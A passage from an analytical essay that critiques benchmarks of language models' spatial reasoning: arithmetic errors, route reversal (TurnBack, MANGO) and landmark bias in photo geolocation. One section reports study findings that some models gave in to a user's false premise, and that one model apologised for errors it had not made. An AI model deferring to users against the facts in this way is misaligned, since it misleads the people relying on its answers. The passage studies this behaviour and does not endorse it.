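where $u$ is the chance that the model reads and uses the facts correctly, $r$ is the chance that it then chooses a valid method, and $c$ is the chance that it gets the arithmetic right. If a tester treats $S$ as $r$, reading and arithmetic errors will look like bad spatial reasoning. Supplying facts can even lower a score, if a model that could have answered from memory makes a mistake in a long calculation.

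In one of Bao and colleagues' examples, a model was asked for the distance from the White House to the Pentagon. It chose the right formula and substituted the coordinates correctly, but got a square root wrong and answered 13.43 km instead of 3.34 km. Even with the right square root, it would have answered about 4.2 km because of rounding. The answer scored 0 out of 10, though the method was fine.

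Rounding matters more within a city because the coordinates are so close together. To find the bearing from the British Museum to the Tower of London, a model that worked to four decimal places had to combine 0.0006 and −0.0002. It got 108.3 degrees, close to the correct 109.7. If the second number had been off by 0.0001, the bearing would have moved by eight or nine degrees and the answer would have lost about two marks. Rounding errors like this may partly explain GPT-4o's score of 1.80 out of 10 on directions. The newer GPT-4.1 scored much higher on bearings in GPSBench, but those points were at least 100 km apart and often on different continents, and the marking was also different.

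Longer calculations also go wrong at larger scales. Truong and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 for the area of a four-sided region in Australia. It named the right formula, wrote that an "approximate calculation" gave the result, and answered 2.2 million square kilometres, about six times the correct area.

Whether arithmetic errors should count depends on the claim being tested. Bao and colleagues gave models raw coordinates to test whether a model can act as a "spatial computing engine", so for their purpose a wrong square root is a failure. The same error hardly matters for an assistant that can run code or use a calculator, and it is weak evidence that the model misunderstands space.

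### Whether models use the facts they are given

Perez did the arithmetic in advance, so the written brief gives the models finished figures for the area within a short walk of one point, such as its population density and the number of shops of each type. Perez tested 11 open models, with between 1 and 14 billion parameters, in 16 configurations (some with an optional thinking mode on or off), using one location each in Chicago, Paris and Hanoi. For each city, the model answered two ordinary questions and then one in which the user asserted something false. Perez ran each conversation ten times.

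The models made reading errors even when they had no arithmetic to do. Depending on the configuration, between 5% and 31% of all claims misstated or misinterpreted the brief. The smallest models sometimes attached a number to the wrong label, for example by giving the number of car parks as the number of convenience stores. One reported a density of 40,545 people per square kilometre as 48.

Some models also accepted a false premise. The Chicago brief lists 119 places of interest and no supermarket, but the user mentions supermarkets within an easy walk and asks whether the area would suit a keen cook. Llama-3.1-8B said in its first two answers that the brief listed no supermarket, then accepted the user's claim in eight of ten runs. Gemma-3-12B apologised in six of ten runs for an error it hadn't made. A model got one point for each run in which it used the brief to reject the premise, and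 half a point for hedging. The maximum over the three cities was 30. Gemma 4 scored about 23, the Qwen3 models between 10 and 20.5, and the Gemma 3 and Llama models between 1 and 6.5. Size mattered less than model family, since the smallest Qwen3 model beat Gemma-3-12B.

Perez interprets these failures as cases where a model's prior beliefs about a place override the data. The Hanoi results partly fit this. The user says that hardly anyone lives in the Old Quarter because it is a commercial and tourist area, which matches its reputation, and the models averaged only 14% of the available points there, against 65% in Chicago. But because the user states the premise, a model may be deferring to the user. Most models that read the Hanoi brief correctly in their first two answers accepted the user's claim in the third, which suggests that the claim, and not a prior belief, led to the error. One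 could test this by having the user assert something equally false that contradicts the area's reputation, since a model that accepted it just as often would be deferring.

The Paris premise has another weakness. The user calls the area one of the lower-density parts of the city, but the brief gives only the area's own density, about 26,800 people per square kilometre. To reject the premise properly, a model has to know that Paris as a whole averages around 20,000. Some models wrongly described the area as less dense than average, but they may have lacked that fact rather than failed to use the brief.

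It can also be hard to tell where a claim came from. Perez used Claude Fable 5.1 to label the claims, and it agreed with a human annotator on 85% of the 2,203 claims they both labeled. Many disagreements were over statements such as "convenience stores offer limited fresh produce", which the human treated as an inference from the brief and Claude treated as outside knowledge, and both readings seem fair.

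### Tracing a single error

To find out why a model got a question wrong, a tester can ask for the facts separately, then repeat the question with the facts supplied, and then repeat it with the calculations done as well. Together, the later answers narrow down the cause.

| Facts asked separately | Question with facts | Question with facts and calculations | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Missing fact |
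| Right | Right | Right | Known fact not used |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Arithmetic |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Misreading, faulty reasoning or a bad answer key |

The last row still mixes several causes, and someone would have to read the answers to separate them. This is feasible by hand for the 22 direction questions but not for 54,000 multiple-choice ones. Each version also needs several runs, because a model's answers to the same prompt can vary. On the Hanoi premise, Qwen3-14B in thinking mode rejected the user's claim outright in two of its ten runs and accepted it completely in another.

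## Testing routes instead of landmarks: the route reversal experiment

TurnBack has language models reverse a written walking route, but its prompt requires much more than a reversal, so in practice it doesn't isolate route knowledge very well. Luo and colleagues chose the task because they think it separates route knowledge from both vision and landmark knowledge. Route reversal seems a natural way to test a model on supplied facts, because if the instructions give each distance and turn, the way back follows from them, however little the model knows about the city.

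### How the experiment works

Luo and colleagues used OpenRouteService, a free route planner, to generate the 36,000 walking routes of 500 to 2,500 metres in 12 cities, and split them equally into easy, medium and hard. After a model writes directions for the way back, a program called PathBuilder draws them as a line on a street map.

The return rate is the share of answers that end within 20 metres of the start. The similarity score combines seven comparisons between the drawn line and the original route, including length, overlap and the greatest distance between them. Luo and colleagues treat a score above 80 as strong resemblance and one below 50 as dissimilarity. They tested 11 models, with six runs per route.

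| Difficulty | Average length (m) | Average turns | Return rate, worst to best model (%) | Similarity, worst to best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 925 | 4.6 | 4.06 to 14.46 | 40.0 to 67.3 |
| Medium | 1,598 | 7.8 | 1.79 to 7.63 | 36.2 to 51.3 |
| Hard | 2,032 | 13.2 | 0.14 to 0.87 | 24.0 to 34.0 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest return rate on the easy routes, and Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest. The text of the paper gives a lower maximum than its table. The text puts the easy return rates between 4.0% and 11.9%, and the conclusion puts them below 12%, but the table lists o3 at 12.25% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 14.46%. The third-best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 11.93%, and one passage still refers to nine models rather than 11, so the researchers probably added the two newest models late and didn't update the text. Luo and colleagues kept the lower figure in the version they published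 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing.

A constant rate of error per turn would produce much the same steep fall from easy to hard routes. If Gemini 2.5 Pro had a 66% chance of getting each turn right and needed all of them, it would return on about 14% of routes with 4.6 turns, 4% of those with 7.8 and 0.4% of those with 13.2. Its actual rates were 14.5%, 7.6% and 0.6%. The near-zero scores on hard routes therefore don't require a separate explanation, and they don't show what goes wrong at each turn.

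### A reversal worked by hand

Suppose the instructions are to walk east for 100 metres, turn left and walk 200 metres, then turn right and walk 50 metres. The walker goes east, north and east again, and ends up 150 metres east and 200 metres north of the start. The way back is to walk west for 50 metres, turn left and walk 200 metres, then turn right and walk 100 metres.

To get this answer, one can list the distances in reverse order, list the turns in reverse order, and swap left and right. Only the first heading takes any spatial working. Let $h_1$ be the first heading of the original route in degrees clockwise from north, and let $t_1, \dots, t_{n-1}$ be its turns, with right turns positive and left turns negative. The heading on the last leg is

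$$h_n = h_1 + \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} t_i$$

To return, the walker sets off in the direction $h_n + 180°$, then makes the turns $-t_{n-1}, \dots, -t_1$. In the example, the left and right turns cancel, so the last leg heads east and the way back starts west. Working out the way back requires no map, landmarks or knowledge of the city.

Reversing the instructions line by line fails, because each one pairs a turn with the distance that follows it, and on the way back that distance comes before the turn. Someone who doesn't re-pair the turns and distances might write "west 50 metres, right 200 metres, west 100 metres", which ends 400 metres north of the original starting point.

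Luo and colleagues give an example of the shortcut they want to prevent, in which "turn left and walk 500 meters southeast" becomes "turn right and walk 500 meters northwest". The compass direction is correct, but the right turn should come after the 500 metres. They are right that such swapping doesn't reliably work. However, the mistake here is attaching the turn to the wrong stretch of the route, and a model that swaps the directions and puts each turn after the correct stretch gets every turn correct.

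### What the prompt adds to the task

The prompt's instructions are to use "no simple inversion" and to understand the route thoroughly instead of merely reversing its steps. A model that follows them has to find another way to produce the answer that inversion would give. It might rebuild the route on an imagined map, which is harder and gives it more chances to make a mistake.

The prompt also begins by asking the model to generate a road network for the city from its own knowledge, and later asks for nearby landmarks. Both requests require recall, which the task doesn't otherwise need. A model with a poor memory of Toronto's streets could easily invent a network, then write directions that follow it instead of the instructions. Luo and colleagues also asked what is visible along the way, and found no correct examples when they checked by hand.

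The prompt also states twice that the first instruction must give an absolute direction such as north. Models often broke this rule, and Luo and colleagues attribute 4–16% of the failures to answers with no usable first direction. They suggest that the models may lack an internal spatial framework. The first direction is the only part of the answer that a model can't copy from the prompt, so a model may omit it because it can't work it out. But it may also have overlooked the rule or imitated the style of ordinary directions.

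The instructions don't always contain enough information to work out the return route's first heading exactly. The paper's sample route runs about 760 metres through Toronto in 14 steps, starting west, with five right turns, two left turns, a "slight right", a "slight left" and several instructions to keep left or right. If the ordinary turns are all 90 degrees, the last leg heads roughly south, so the way back starts roughly north. But OpenRouteService uses "slight" for any turn between 11 and 44 degrees, so the two slight turns alone could shift that heading by up to 33 degrees either way. Luo and colleagues say they gave coordinates with each instruction, which would help, but the sample gives them only for the starting point.

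Luo and colleagues classify 21% of the failures they analysed as "superficiality", which mostly means inverting the direction words despite the ban. In a sample of 200 answers, the four models they examined gave their direction words an average probability of 98–99% when inverting, and 90–93% when apparently reasoning about the geography. They suggest using high probabilities to detect superficial answers, but high probabilities are also justified if inverting works. The paper doesn't report whether the inverted answers got back to the start more often than the others, which would be more useful to know.

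### What PathBuilder adds

A correct answer counts only if PathBuilder also processes it correctly. The program converts each instruction into a command, updating a heading at each turn and a position after each distance. It then connects the resulting points with a routing engine.

Tracking position this way can't be enough by itself, given the 20-metre tolerance. If the start and destination are 500 metres apart in a straight line and the first heading is wrong by an angle $\varepsilon$, the whole route swings round, and its end misses by

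$$2 \times 500 \times \sin(\varepsilon/2)$$

metres. An error of 2.3 degrees already uses up the tolerance. A model that gives the nearest of eight compass directions can be off by 22.5 degrees, which would put the end 195 metres away. PathBuilder therefore has to use the street map to correct headings, and Luo and colleagues' account of its limitations shows that it does consult the map as it goes.

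In tests on 6,000 routes in each of three cities, PathBuilder reproduced 96% of the routes in Toronto, 94% in Munich and 90% in Tokyo. Most of its errors came from vague words such as "slight". It also has trouble with roundabouts and with dense networks of footpaths, such as those at a railway station. It can stop too early where the map data splits one street into several parts.

These success rates are high, but they don't measure how often PathBuilder would trace a perfect answer back to the start. The test counted a route as reproduced if its similarity was at least 85%, and such a route can still end more than 20 metres from the right place. In the test, PathBuilder also presumably had the route planner's own wording and an accurate first heading, while a model writes in its own words. The easy routes produced by o1 and o3 were on average only 71% as long as the originals. A correct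 reversal has the same length as the original, so either these models left out steps or PathBuilder cut their routes short.

A simple control would help show how much of the failure is due to the models. A short script could reverse the order of the steps, swap left and right, take the first heading from the map data and pass the result to PathBuilder. If 90% of these routes returned to the start, the models would clearly be responsible for their 4–14% return rates, but if only 40% did, the test itself could account for many of the failures. Luo and colleagues report no such baseline, and no results for people who had read the same instructions.

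The consistency measure has a separate problem. Luo and colleagues compare the six answers for each route in pairs, calculate the standard deviation of the 15 similarity scores, and treat a smaller spread as greater robustness. If all six answers were equally unlike one another, the 15 scores would be identical and the model would get a perfect robustness score. The published maps show that GPT-4o does draw very different routes from the same prompt, but the robustness scores are a poor measure of how inconsistent it is.

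### Whether the failures show an architectural deficit

Luo and colleagues conclude that the failures come from a basic flaw in how the models are built, which a better prompt could not fix. Three of their four reasons, already described, concern how poorly models learn coordinates and obscure place names. The fourth concerns geometry. Language models combine information through attention, a mechanism that weights each piece of text by its relevance to the others. Attention has no built-in operation for rotating or shifting a position, so Luo and colleagues expect errors in heading to build up along a route. They cite earlier research in which models handled multi-step problems by matching fragments they had seen before.

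The geometric argument has some direct support. In a separate check on 300 routes, the researchers asked GPT-4o roughly where it had ended up relative to the start. In one case the route went west for 100 metres, then right for 300 metres. GPT-4o placed the end to the southwest, although a right turn from west leads north. It gave the wrong direction for 32% of the easy routes, 56% of the medium ones and 85% of the hard ones. If it was choosing among eight compass directions, its result on the hard routes was about what guessing would give. (The text says that it was right in about half the cases, but these figures average 42%.)

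This is better evidence of faulty reasoning than the return rates, because answering the question takes no knowledge of the city and doesn't involve PathBuilder. It still doesn't show that the architecture is responsible. All 11 models are probably built on attention, yet o3 returned on nearly twice as many easy routes as GPT-4o. GPT-4o usually answers without long working, and written working should help with a task like adding up a dozen turns. Reversing a route requires neither coordinates nor names, so the three reasons about them matter here mainly because the prompt requires models to recall a road network from memory.

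The claim that better prompts barely help is also weakly supported. The paper describes only one refinement, repeating the rule about the first direction, and the researchers say in an appendix that they deliberately avoided detailed prompt engineering. Results on other spatial tasks suggest that prompts can matter a lot. *SpatialBench* tested four models on finding the shortest path through small mazes. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed completely when it had to answer directly and reached 78% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 86% to 34% when the same kind of maze appeared as a visual grid instead of raw text tokens. A five-by-five maze is much simpler than Toronto, but Haiku evidently had an ability that the direct-answer prompt did not bring out.

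### What happened when the researchers added a map

Luo and colleagues also tried adding a street map, showing only streets and important places, to the prompts for 200 easy routes in Toronto. With the map, GPT-4o's return rate rose from 6.4% to 43.7%, and its average similarity rose from 41.06 to 73.08.

They write that the gain from the map "does not establish the mechanism", because the map may have helped GPT-4o to reason about space or may have let it bypass the text by following streets in the picture. They add that a map makes the system more useful without fixing the architecture.

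The map also supplies the road network that the model has to remember under the original prompt. If that explains the gain, the result resembles what happened when Truong and colleagues added coordinates to questions about directions, and missing facts caused many of the original failures. But the map also shows which way the streets run, so it may have helped mostly with the first heading. One could separate these explanations by giving the model the street network as text, or only the correct first heading. If the heading alone raised the return rate to about 40%, the model's memory of the streets would hardly matter.

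Luo and colleagues may also have compared GPT-4o's results on 200 Toronto routes with the map to its results on routes from all 12 cities without it. The similarity score without the map, 41.06, is identical to GPT-4o's average over the easy routes in all 12 cities. Toronto has a fairly regular street plan and was PathBuilder's best city, so part of the gain may come from easier routes, but this seems unlikely to account for a sevenfold increase. Even with the map, GPT-4o failed on more than half of the routes.

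### Newer models

The models in TurnBack date from early 2025 or before, so its scores are weak evidence of what models can do at the end of 2026. The closest recent evidence comes from a different task, Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, in which a model looks at about 20 photographs of an apartment and draws a floor plan that shows how the rooms connect. A score of 0 matches a random baseline and 1 is perfect. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0. GPT-5.5, one of the top three models when the benchmark came out in May 2026, scored 0.362. Gemini 4 Carbon has since reached 0.586, level with the human average, although the human volunteers did only 12 of the 50 apartments.

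Assembling rooms from photographs differs from reversing a list of turns and also depends on vision, but both tasks require a model to combine local pieces into a layout. Models have improved quickly at the first task, so it is risky to assume that they haven't improved at the second. Current models would probably do much better on the plain reversal. It is harder to guess how they would do with TurnBack's full prompt, since PathBuilder may limit the score.

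### MANGO and the complaint about premature survey questions

*MANGO* (Ding, Fang and colleagues, 2024), which Luo and colleagues cite as an example of premature survey inquiry, tests something very close to route reversal. It uses 53 mazes from text adventure games, in which a player types moves such as "north" and reads a description of each new place. The model first reads a walkthrough, a record of one player's moves and what the game displayed after each. It then answers two kinds of question. For a destination question, the model is given a starting place and a list of moves and must say where they lead. For a route question, it must say how to get from one place to another.

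In the main example, from the game Zork I, the walkthrough goes from the Dome Room to the Altar in three steps, and the question is how to get back. The answer is north, north and up, which reverses those steps. Ding and colleagues call a question easy if the route uses only moves from the walkthrough and hard if it needs at least one other move, usually the reverse of a recorded one. They tested these reverse moves in the games and removed any that didn't work.

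On the questions that both models attempted, the results were as follows.

| Model | Destination, easy (%) | Destination, hard (%) | Route, easy (%) | Route, hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86 | 59 | 58 | 48 |
| GPT-3.5 | 57 | 32 | 15 | 3 |

The complaint is mostly unfair to MANGO. Its easy questions test whether a model knows the individual connections, and they are scored separately, so a reader can check this before interpreting the scores on hard questions. GPT-3.5's 3% on hard routes is weak evidence of how well it can reverse moves, because it scored only 15% when no reversal was necessary. Luo and colleagues are partly right by their own definitions, since they count planning a route as survey knowledge, and some MANGO routes join parts of the walkthrough that the player never walked in sequence.

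MANGO also comes closer than TurnBack to a test that supplies the facts. The walkthrough contains the connections, the prompt lists the legal moves and the places, and the moves use compass directions, so the model never has to add up left and right turns. GPT-4 got 48% of MANGO's hard routes right, while the newer GPT-4o returned to the start on 6% of TurnBack's easy ones. The tests differ in many ways, including route length and marking, so the gap doesn't measure how much having to recall the map and track headings lowers scores. It still suggests that older models could often retrace a path when the task was stated cleanly. Recall may also have helped GPT-4 in MANGO, because Zork is famous and players have published maps of it.

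Ding and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 choose the next move in 284 short game situations. Here too, both models did significantly better when the prompt spelled out how to reach the neighbouring places. The walkthrough already contained that information, so the models had failed to extract or use it.

The human results show how much scores on a retracing test depend on the time and aids available. Ding and colleagues write that humans answered a random sample perfectly, but their detailed results give 100% on destination questions and 82% on route questions. The humans were students who co-wrote the paper. They took notes or drew maps and spent about half an hour on each route question. Few models in 2024 did nearly as much working before they answered.

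### Whether people learn landmarks, routes and layouts in order

The complaint about premature survey questions depends on Siegel and White's claim that people acquire landmark, route and survey knowledge in that order. Montello (1998), in *A new framework for understanding the acquisition of spatial knowledge*, proposed instead that people start to acquire all three on their first trip and improve them continuously. Someone who has walked around an unfamiliar city for half an hour can usually point very roughly towards the station.

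Ishikawa and Montello (2006) tested this by driving people along two unfamiliar routes once a week for ten weeks. *The Acquisition of Survey Knowledge by Individuals With Down Syndrome* describes how the participants pointed to buildings they couldn't see and estimated distances. A small minority had fairly accurate survey knowledge after the first drive, about another quarter acquired it by the end, and some learned very little. The results count against both the idea that everyone follows a fixed sequence and the idea that everyone improves smoothly.

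Kim and Bock point out that most earlier experiments used simple routes, with no more than 13 points where people had to choose a direction, so participants might have passed through all the stages before the first test. They built a harder task, in which 60 people walked on a treadmill through a virtual city with three routes and 30 decision points. Participants took tests after each of ten trials. All three kinds of knowledge grew gradually from the first trial, so people were acquiring survey knowledge while their landmark and route knowledge was still far from complete. Ying and colleagues found a similar pattern on real streets. Between the first and third walks, recall of turns rose from 54% to 67%, and the average pointing error fell from 51 to 39 degrees.

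So the strict order is probably wrong even for people walking through a city. Kim and Bock also warn that their result may not hold for people who learn from maps, and a language model's training is even further from walking. The training text includes atlases, lists of coordinates and statements such as "Lyon is south-east of Paris", in no particular order. A model can give the direction from Paris to Lyon without being able to name any road between them, so there is no reason to withhold questions about direction until it has learned the roads.

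Some questions depend on others for a simpler reason, which comes from the question itself and not from how people develop. Nobody can plan a new route through a maze without knowing which rooms connect, so it makes sense to test the connections in the same maze, as MANGO does. The dependence can also run the other way. Luo and colleagues say that reversing a route involves working out where the destination lies relative to the start. Ying and colleagues tested survey knowledge with almost the same judgement, an arrow from the start towards each building. TurnBack goes further and prompts the model for a road network of the whole city before it has reversed a single turn, so it is a clearer case of premature survey inquiry than MANGO.

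## Landmarks in photographs: how they help, mislead and skew geolocation tests

Luo and colleagues kept photographs out of TurnBack because a wrong answer about an image is hard to trace. A text question names the landmark and asks for a fact about it, but in photo geolocation the model has to recognise the landmark itself, which may immediately reveal the location. How much this raises a score depends on how many test photographs contain landmarks, which depends on who took the photographs and why.

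### How researchers choose the photographs

The older test sets come from Flickr, a photo-sharing site. *HoloGeo* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes three: IM2GPS, with 237 photographs; IM2GPS3K, with 3,000 from the same collection; and YFCC4K, with 4,000 drawn at random from a much larger collection. People on holiday tend to photograph landmarks such as cathedrals rather than ordinary places such as car parks, so a test set of holiday pictures rewards a model for recognising landmarks.

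Zhou and colleagues describe IM2GPS and IM2GPS3K as mainly landmark-centred images and YFCC4K as more diverse, but they don't report how many images in any of the three show landmarks. Scores from GLOBE, a model built for geolocation, are consistent with this description. It placed 40.2% of IM2GPS3K images within 25 km of their true location, but only 18.0% of YFCC4K images. However, YFCC4K is a random sample of Flickr and presumably also includes close-ups of flowers and pets that nobody could place, so this gap can't be used to estimate the share of landmark images.

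Many later sets use street-level images, which show whatever is beside the road. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) built three new sets for *From Pixels to Places* because models may have seen IM2GPS3K and YFCC4K in training and because the researchers wanted a wider range of settings. The largest has 6,152 street scenes from 396 cities in 123 countries. The second has 2,929 pictures that Google Maps users took of restaurants, hotels, parks and similar places in the United States. The third has 220 of the researchers' own photographs.

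The street scenes were the easier of the two large sets. Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right city for 44.1% of them, with a median error of 4.2 km, but for only 26.4% of the Google Maps pictures, with a median error of 150.4 km. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to the many indoor pictures in the Google Maps set. They had also removed street scenes without signs or other clear clues, which must have raised the street-scene scores. So replacing tourist snapshots with street scenes doesn't automatically make a test harder.

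Epoch AI's *GeoBench* page describes a test that separates kinds of photograph by using five maps from GeoGuessr, an online game in which players guess where a Street View image was taken. Two of the maps are general mixes, one is urban, one is rural, and one consists of users' own photographs. Each has about 100 images, though some of the more expensive models were tested on as few as 20. A guess earns the full 5,000 points if it is within 25 metres of the true location, or within 0.001% of the greatest distance between any two locations on the map, whichever is larger. On a world map, that is about 200 metres.

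*Where on Earth?* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents EarthWhere, a benchmark that combines panoramas with video frames. For the panoramas, the model chooses among four countries, usually neighbours. Qian and colleagues sampled 8,041 images and used open-weight models (which anyone can download) to remove those that were easy, such as images with national flags, or had too few clues. They kept the top 500 of the remaining 680 by real players' scores.

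This selection favours images that people can place but that are difficult for open-weight models. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 68.4% of the panoramas right. The best open-weight model got 43.8%, but the others averaged 19.57%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The selection may be partly responsible for that low average.

The 310 video frames come from videos on YouTube and Bilibili, a Chinese video site, in which someone works out a location step by step. People who make such videos presumably choose places that can be identified by piecing together small clues, so these frames probably test that kind of reasoning more than recognition of famous sights.

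### Whether a landmark helps

Li and colleagues had each model record whether the image contained a landmark. They then used logistic regression to estimate how each feature changed the odds of a correct answer. On the street scenes, nearly every model was more likely to name the right city when it had recorded a landmark. Accuracy was also higher for urban and outdoor settings and lower for rural and natural ones.

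The direction of causation is uncertain because the models supplied the labels. A model that recognises a town hall is more likely to label it a landmark than one that identifies it only as an old building with a clock. Recognition would then produce both the label and the right answer, even if the building were no more distinctive than those in other photographs. Having people label the landmarks before the test would avoid this problem.

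The labels also varied a lot by model. Claude 3.5 Haiku reported a landmark in 99.67% of the images, while the figure for the other models was 41.77%. Even the lower figure seems high for ordinary streets, so it probably reflects how loosely models use the word "landmark" more than how many famous buildings the set contains.

### Measuring when a landmark misleads

A landmark can also mislead a model. Las Vegas has a replica of the Eiffel Tower, and Zhou and colleagues report that models placed a photograph of it in the wrong city. They call this landmark bias and measure it by giving a model three versions of each photograph: the full image, the image with the landmark masked, and the landmark alone.

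Let $I_1(y)$, $I_2(y)$ and $I_3(y)$ be the probabilities that the model gives to location $y$ for these three versions, in that order. The true location is $y_t$. The location that the landmark suggests, $y_r$, is the one with the highest probability when the model sees only the landmark. Bias Intensity measures how much the landmark raises the model's confidence in the location it suggests:

$$\text{BI} = \log I_1(y_r) - \log I_2(y_r)$$

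Bias Harmfulness measures how far the landmark moves the model from the true location towards the suggested one:

$$\text{BH} = \big(\log I_2(y_t) - \log I_2(y_r)\big) - \big(\log I_1(y_t) - \log I_1(y_r)\big)$$

Suppose that a model sees the Las Vegas replica and gives Paris a probability of 0.7 and Las Vegas 0.2. With the tower masked, it gives Paris 0.1 and Las Vegas 0.5. In natural logarithms, the intensity is

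$$\ln 0.7 - \ln 0.1 = 1.95$$

and the harmfulness is

$$(\ln 0.5 - \ln 0.1) - (\ln 0.2 - \ln 0.7) = 1.61 + 1.25 = 2.86$$

The model's odds are 5 to 1 for Las Vegas without the tower and 3.5 to 1 for Paris with it. The tower therefore shifts the odds towards Paris by a factor of 17.5, which has a natural logarithm of 2.86.

The harmfulness measure cannot detect the most ordinary way a landmark helps, which is by suggesting the true location. For a photograph of the real Eiffel Tower, the landmark suggests Paris and the true location is Paris, so $y_r$ and $y_t$ are the same and the formula gives zero, however much the tower helped. Zhou and colleagues use the Merlion statue in Singapore as an example of negative harmfulness, meaning a helpful landmark. But if the statue alone makes the model answer "Singapore", the harmfulness should be zero, so either the two labels differed in some detail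 or the example doesn't fit the formula.

Masking also removes ordinary evidence. An object-detection program draws a rectangle around the landmark, and the rectangle may contain trees, shop signs or neighbouring buildings. If the box around the replica tower also covered a casino sign, masking both might leave Las Vegas with a probability of 0.25 instead of 0.5. The harmfulness would then fall to 2.17, although the tower was just as misleading. A box that covered a French restaurant sign could raise the harmfulness, and the sign's effect would be wrongly attributed to the tower. A useful control would be to mask an area of the same size elsewhere in the photograph.

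The effects of an image's parts also don't always add up to the effect of the whole. For one photograph from Ukraine, the model answered "Russia" when it saw only the landmark or only the surroundings, but shifted away from that answer when it saw the whole picture. An experiment that removes one part at a time can't show how much of that shift is due to the landmark and how much to the surroundings.

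The word "landmark" is also very broad here, covering vegetation, climate and signs in a particular language. A sign in Cyrillic script can mislead a model about the country, but it is not a landmark in the sense of a single known place, and masking it removes the kind of clue a careful person would use.

### What LandmarkBias-3K can show

Zhou and colleagues used these measures to build LandmarkBias-3K, a set of 3,000 photographs from two large public collections. They kept only images for which both measures were positive, according to the model Qwen2.5-VL-72B, and removed ambiguous ones by hand.

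Nine of the 12 earlier models they tested came within 25 km of the true location, their standard for getting the city right, on fewer than 20% of the images. The best earlier specialist, GeoAgent, reached 23.57%, and their own model, HoloGeo, reached 27.27%. OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-4o did better than both, at 30.53%.

These scores don't show how common landmark errors are, because the set includes only images in which a landmark misled a model. Calculating the error rate would require the number of photographs screened, including those in which the landmark helped or made no difference.

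The landmarks' effect was often slight, too. The median harmfulness was 0.28, so for half the images the landmark changed the odds by a factor of about 1.3 or less. A model that favoured the true city by 2 to 1 with the landmark masked would still favour it by about 1.5 to 1 in the full image, so an image can qualify even if the model gets it right.

A comparison with the older sets makes the low scores look less remarkable.

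| Model | IM2GPS3K (%) | YFCC4K (%) | LandmarkBias-3K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 27.9 | 11.5 | 16.8 |
| GeoReasoner | 26.5 | 6.3 | 10.7 |
| GeoChat | 34.7 | 17.0 | 19.7 |
| GLOBE | 40.2 | 18.0 | 23.3 |
| HoloGeo | 38.5 | 18.9 | 27.3 |

All five models did better on the supposedly misleading photographs in LandmarkBias-3K than on YFCC4K, a random sample from Flickr. The most likely reason is that YFCC4K contains more pictures that nobody could place. A low score on LandmarkBias-3K is therefore weak evidence that landmarks are to blame. Scoring every model on the masked versions of the same photographs, to see whether accuracy went up, would give stronger evidence. (Another specialist model, TransLocator, has the same three scores on both datasets, so somebody probably copied them by mistake.)

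The evidence that HoloGeo depends less on landmarks has a similar weakness. Zhou and colleagues created it by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 30,000 photographs, with rewards for getting the location right, pointing to several relevant parts of the image, and not relying on a single clue. Training raised the model's score by 10.4 points on LandmarkBias-3K, but also by 12.3 on IM2GPS and 10.6 on IM2GPS3K, so most of the gain could come from better geolocation in general. The training photographs also come from the same two collections as those in LandmarkBias-3K. Zhou and colleagues report that both bias measures were generally lower for HoloGeo than for the original model, which is more direct evidence that it depends less on landmarks.

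It is also unclear how far the selection depends on the model that made it. To check this, the images were also sorted into low, medium and high thirds using a second model, InternVL3-78B. For harmfulness, the two models put 54.88% of the images in the same third, compared with 33.3% expected by chance, and 83.62% in the same or a neighbouring third, compared with 77.8% by chance. So the models agree to some extent on which landmarks are harmful, but another model would probably have selected a noticeably different 3,000 images.

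### Anthropic's comparison with human players

In *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (September 2026), Anthropic wrote that the best language models were "approaching superhuman capabilities for geolocating outdoor photos". The paper examines how models could help someone find and track people.

The test used 6,000 photographs from YFCC100M, the Flickr collection that YFCC4K also comes from. Anthropic removed images that are impossible to place, such as close-ups and drawings, and balanced the rest by continent. The models had no search, tools or metadata. Anthropic took the human scores from a 2024 study of 458 GeoGuessr matches.

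| Model or group | Median error (km) | Within 1 km (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37.0 | 23.7 |
| Mythos 5 | 47.2 | 23.1 |
| Opus 5 | 181 | 18.0 |
| Sonnet 5 | 384 | 9.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 385 | 16.7 |
| GeoGuessr Champion players (top 0.01%) | 151 | not given |
| GeoGuessr Master players | 174 | not given |
| GeoGuessr Gold players | 1,714 | not given |

Anthropic acknowledges that the people and the models saw different images, and it is hard to tell which side this favours. The players could look around and move along the street, while the models got one still photograph from Flickr. But players in a match have limited time and can start on an empty road in Street View. A Flickr photographer has usually pointed the camera at something, and Anthropic had already removed the photographs that were hopeless to locate. If many of the 6,000 photographs show well-known sights, the comparison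 favours the models, but Anthropic gives no breakdown by landmark.

Memorised photographs are a less likely explanation. YFCC100M has been public for years, so models could have seen its images in training. Anthropic repeated the test with photographs from after the models' training data ended and found a similar spread of results. This is good evidence that the models weren't recalling particular pictures, but they could still have relied on landmarks, since a model can recognise the Eiffel Tower in a new photograph.

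One of Anthropic's examples, a photograph of a pub called the Stags Head in Cape Town, is a text version of the Las Vegas problem. Mythos 5 placed it correctly, but Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 both focused on a more famous Stags Head in New Zealand. Sonnet 5 answered Wellington, while Opus 5 eventually answered Melbourne. GPT-4.1 made the same type of error in GPSBench when it named a more prominent town near the correct one.

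*GeoRC* (2026), a benchmark from Georgia Tech, offers a fairer comparison because experts and models worked on the same images. It reports 90% accuracy for the best model and 96% for a team of three leading players, and concludes that the leading models rival experts at naming locations, though not at explaining their answers. The models included GPT-5, which is older than the ones Anthropic tested. Given how much models have improved since, Anthropic's statement is plausible for finding the right area. Anthropic's own results are less impressive for finding the exact spot, since even Mythos Preview was more than 1 km off on 76% of the photographs.

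### Tests with unpublished photographs

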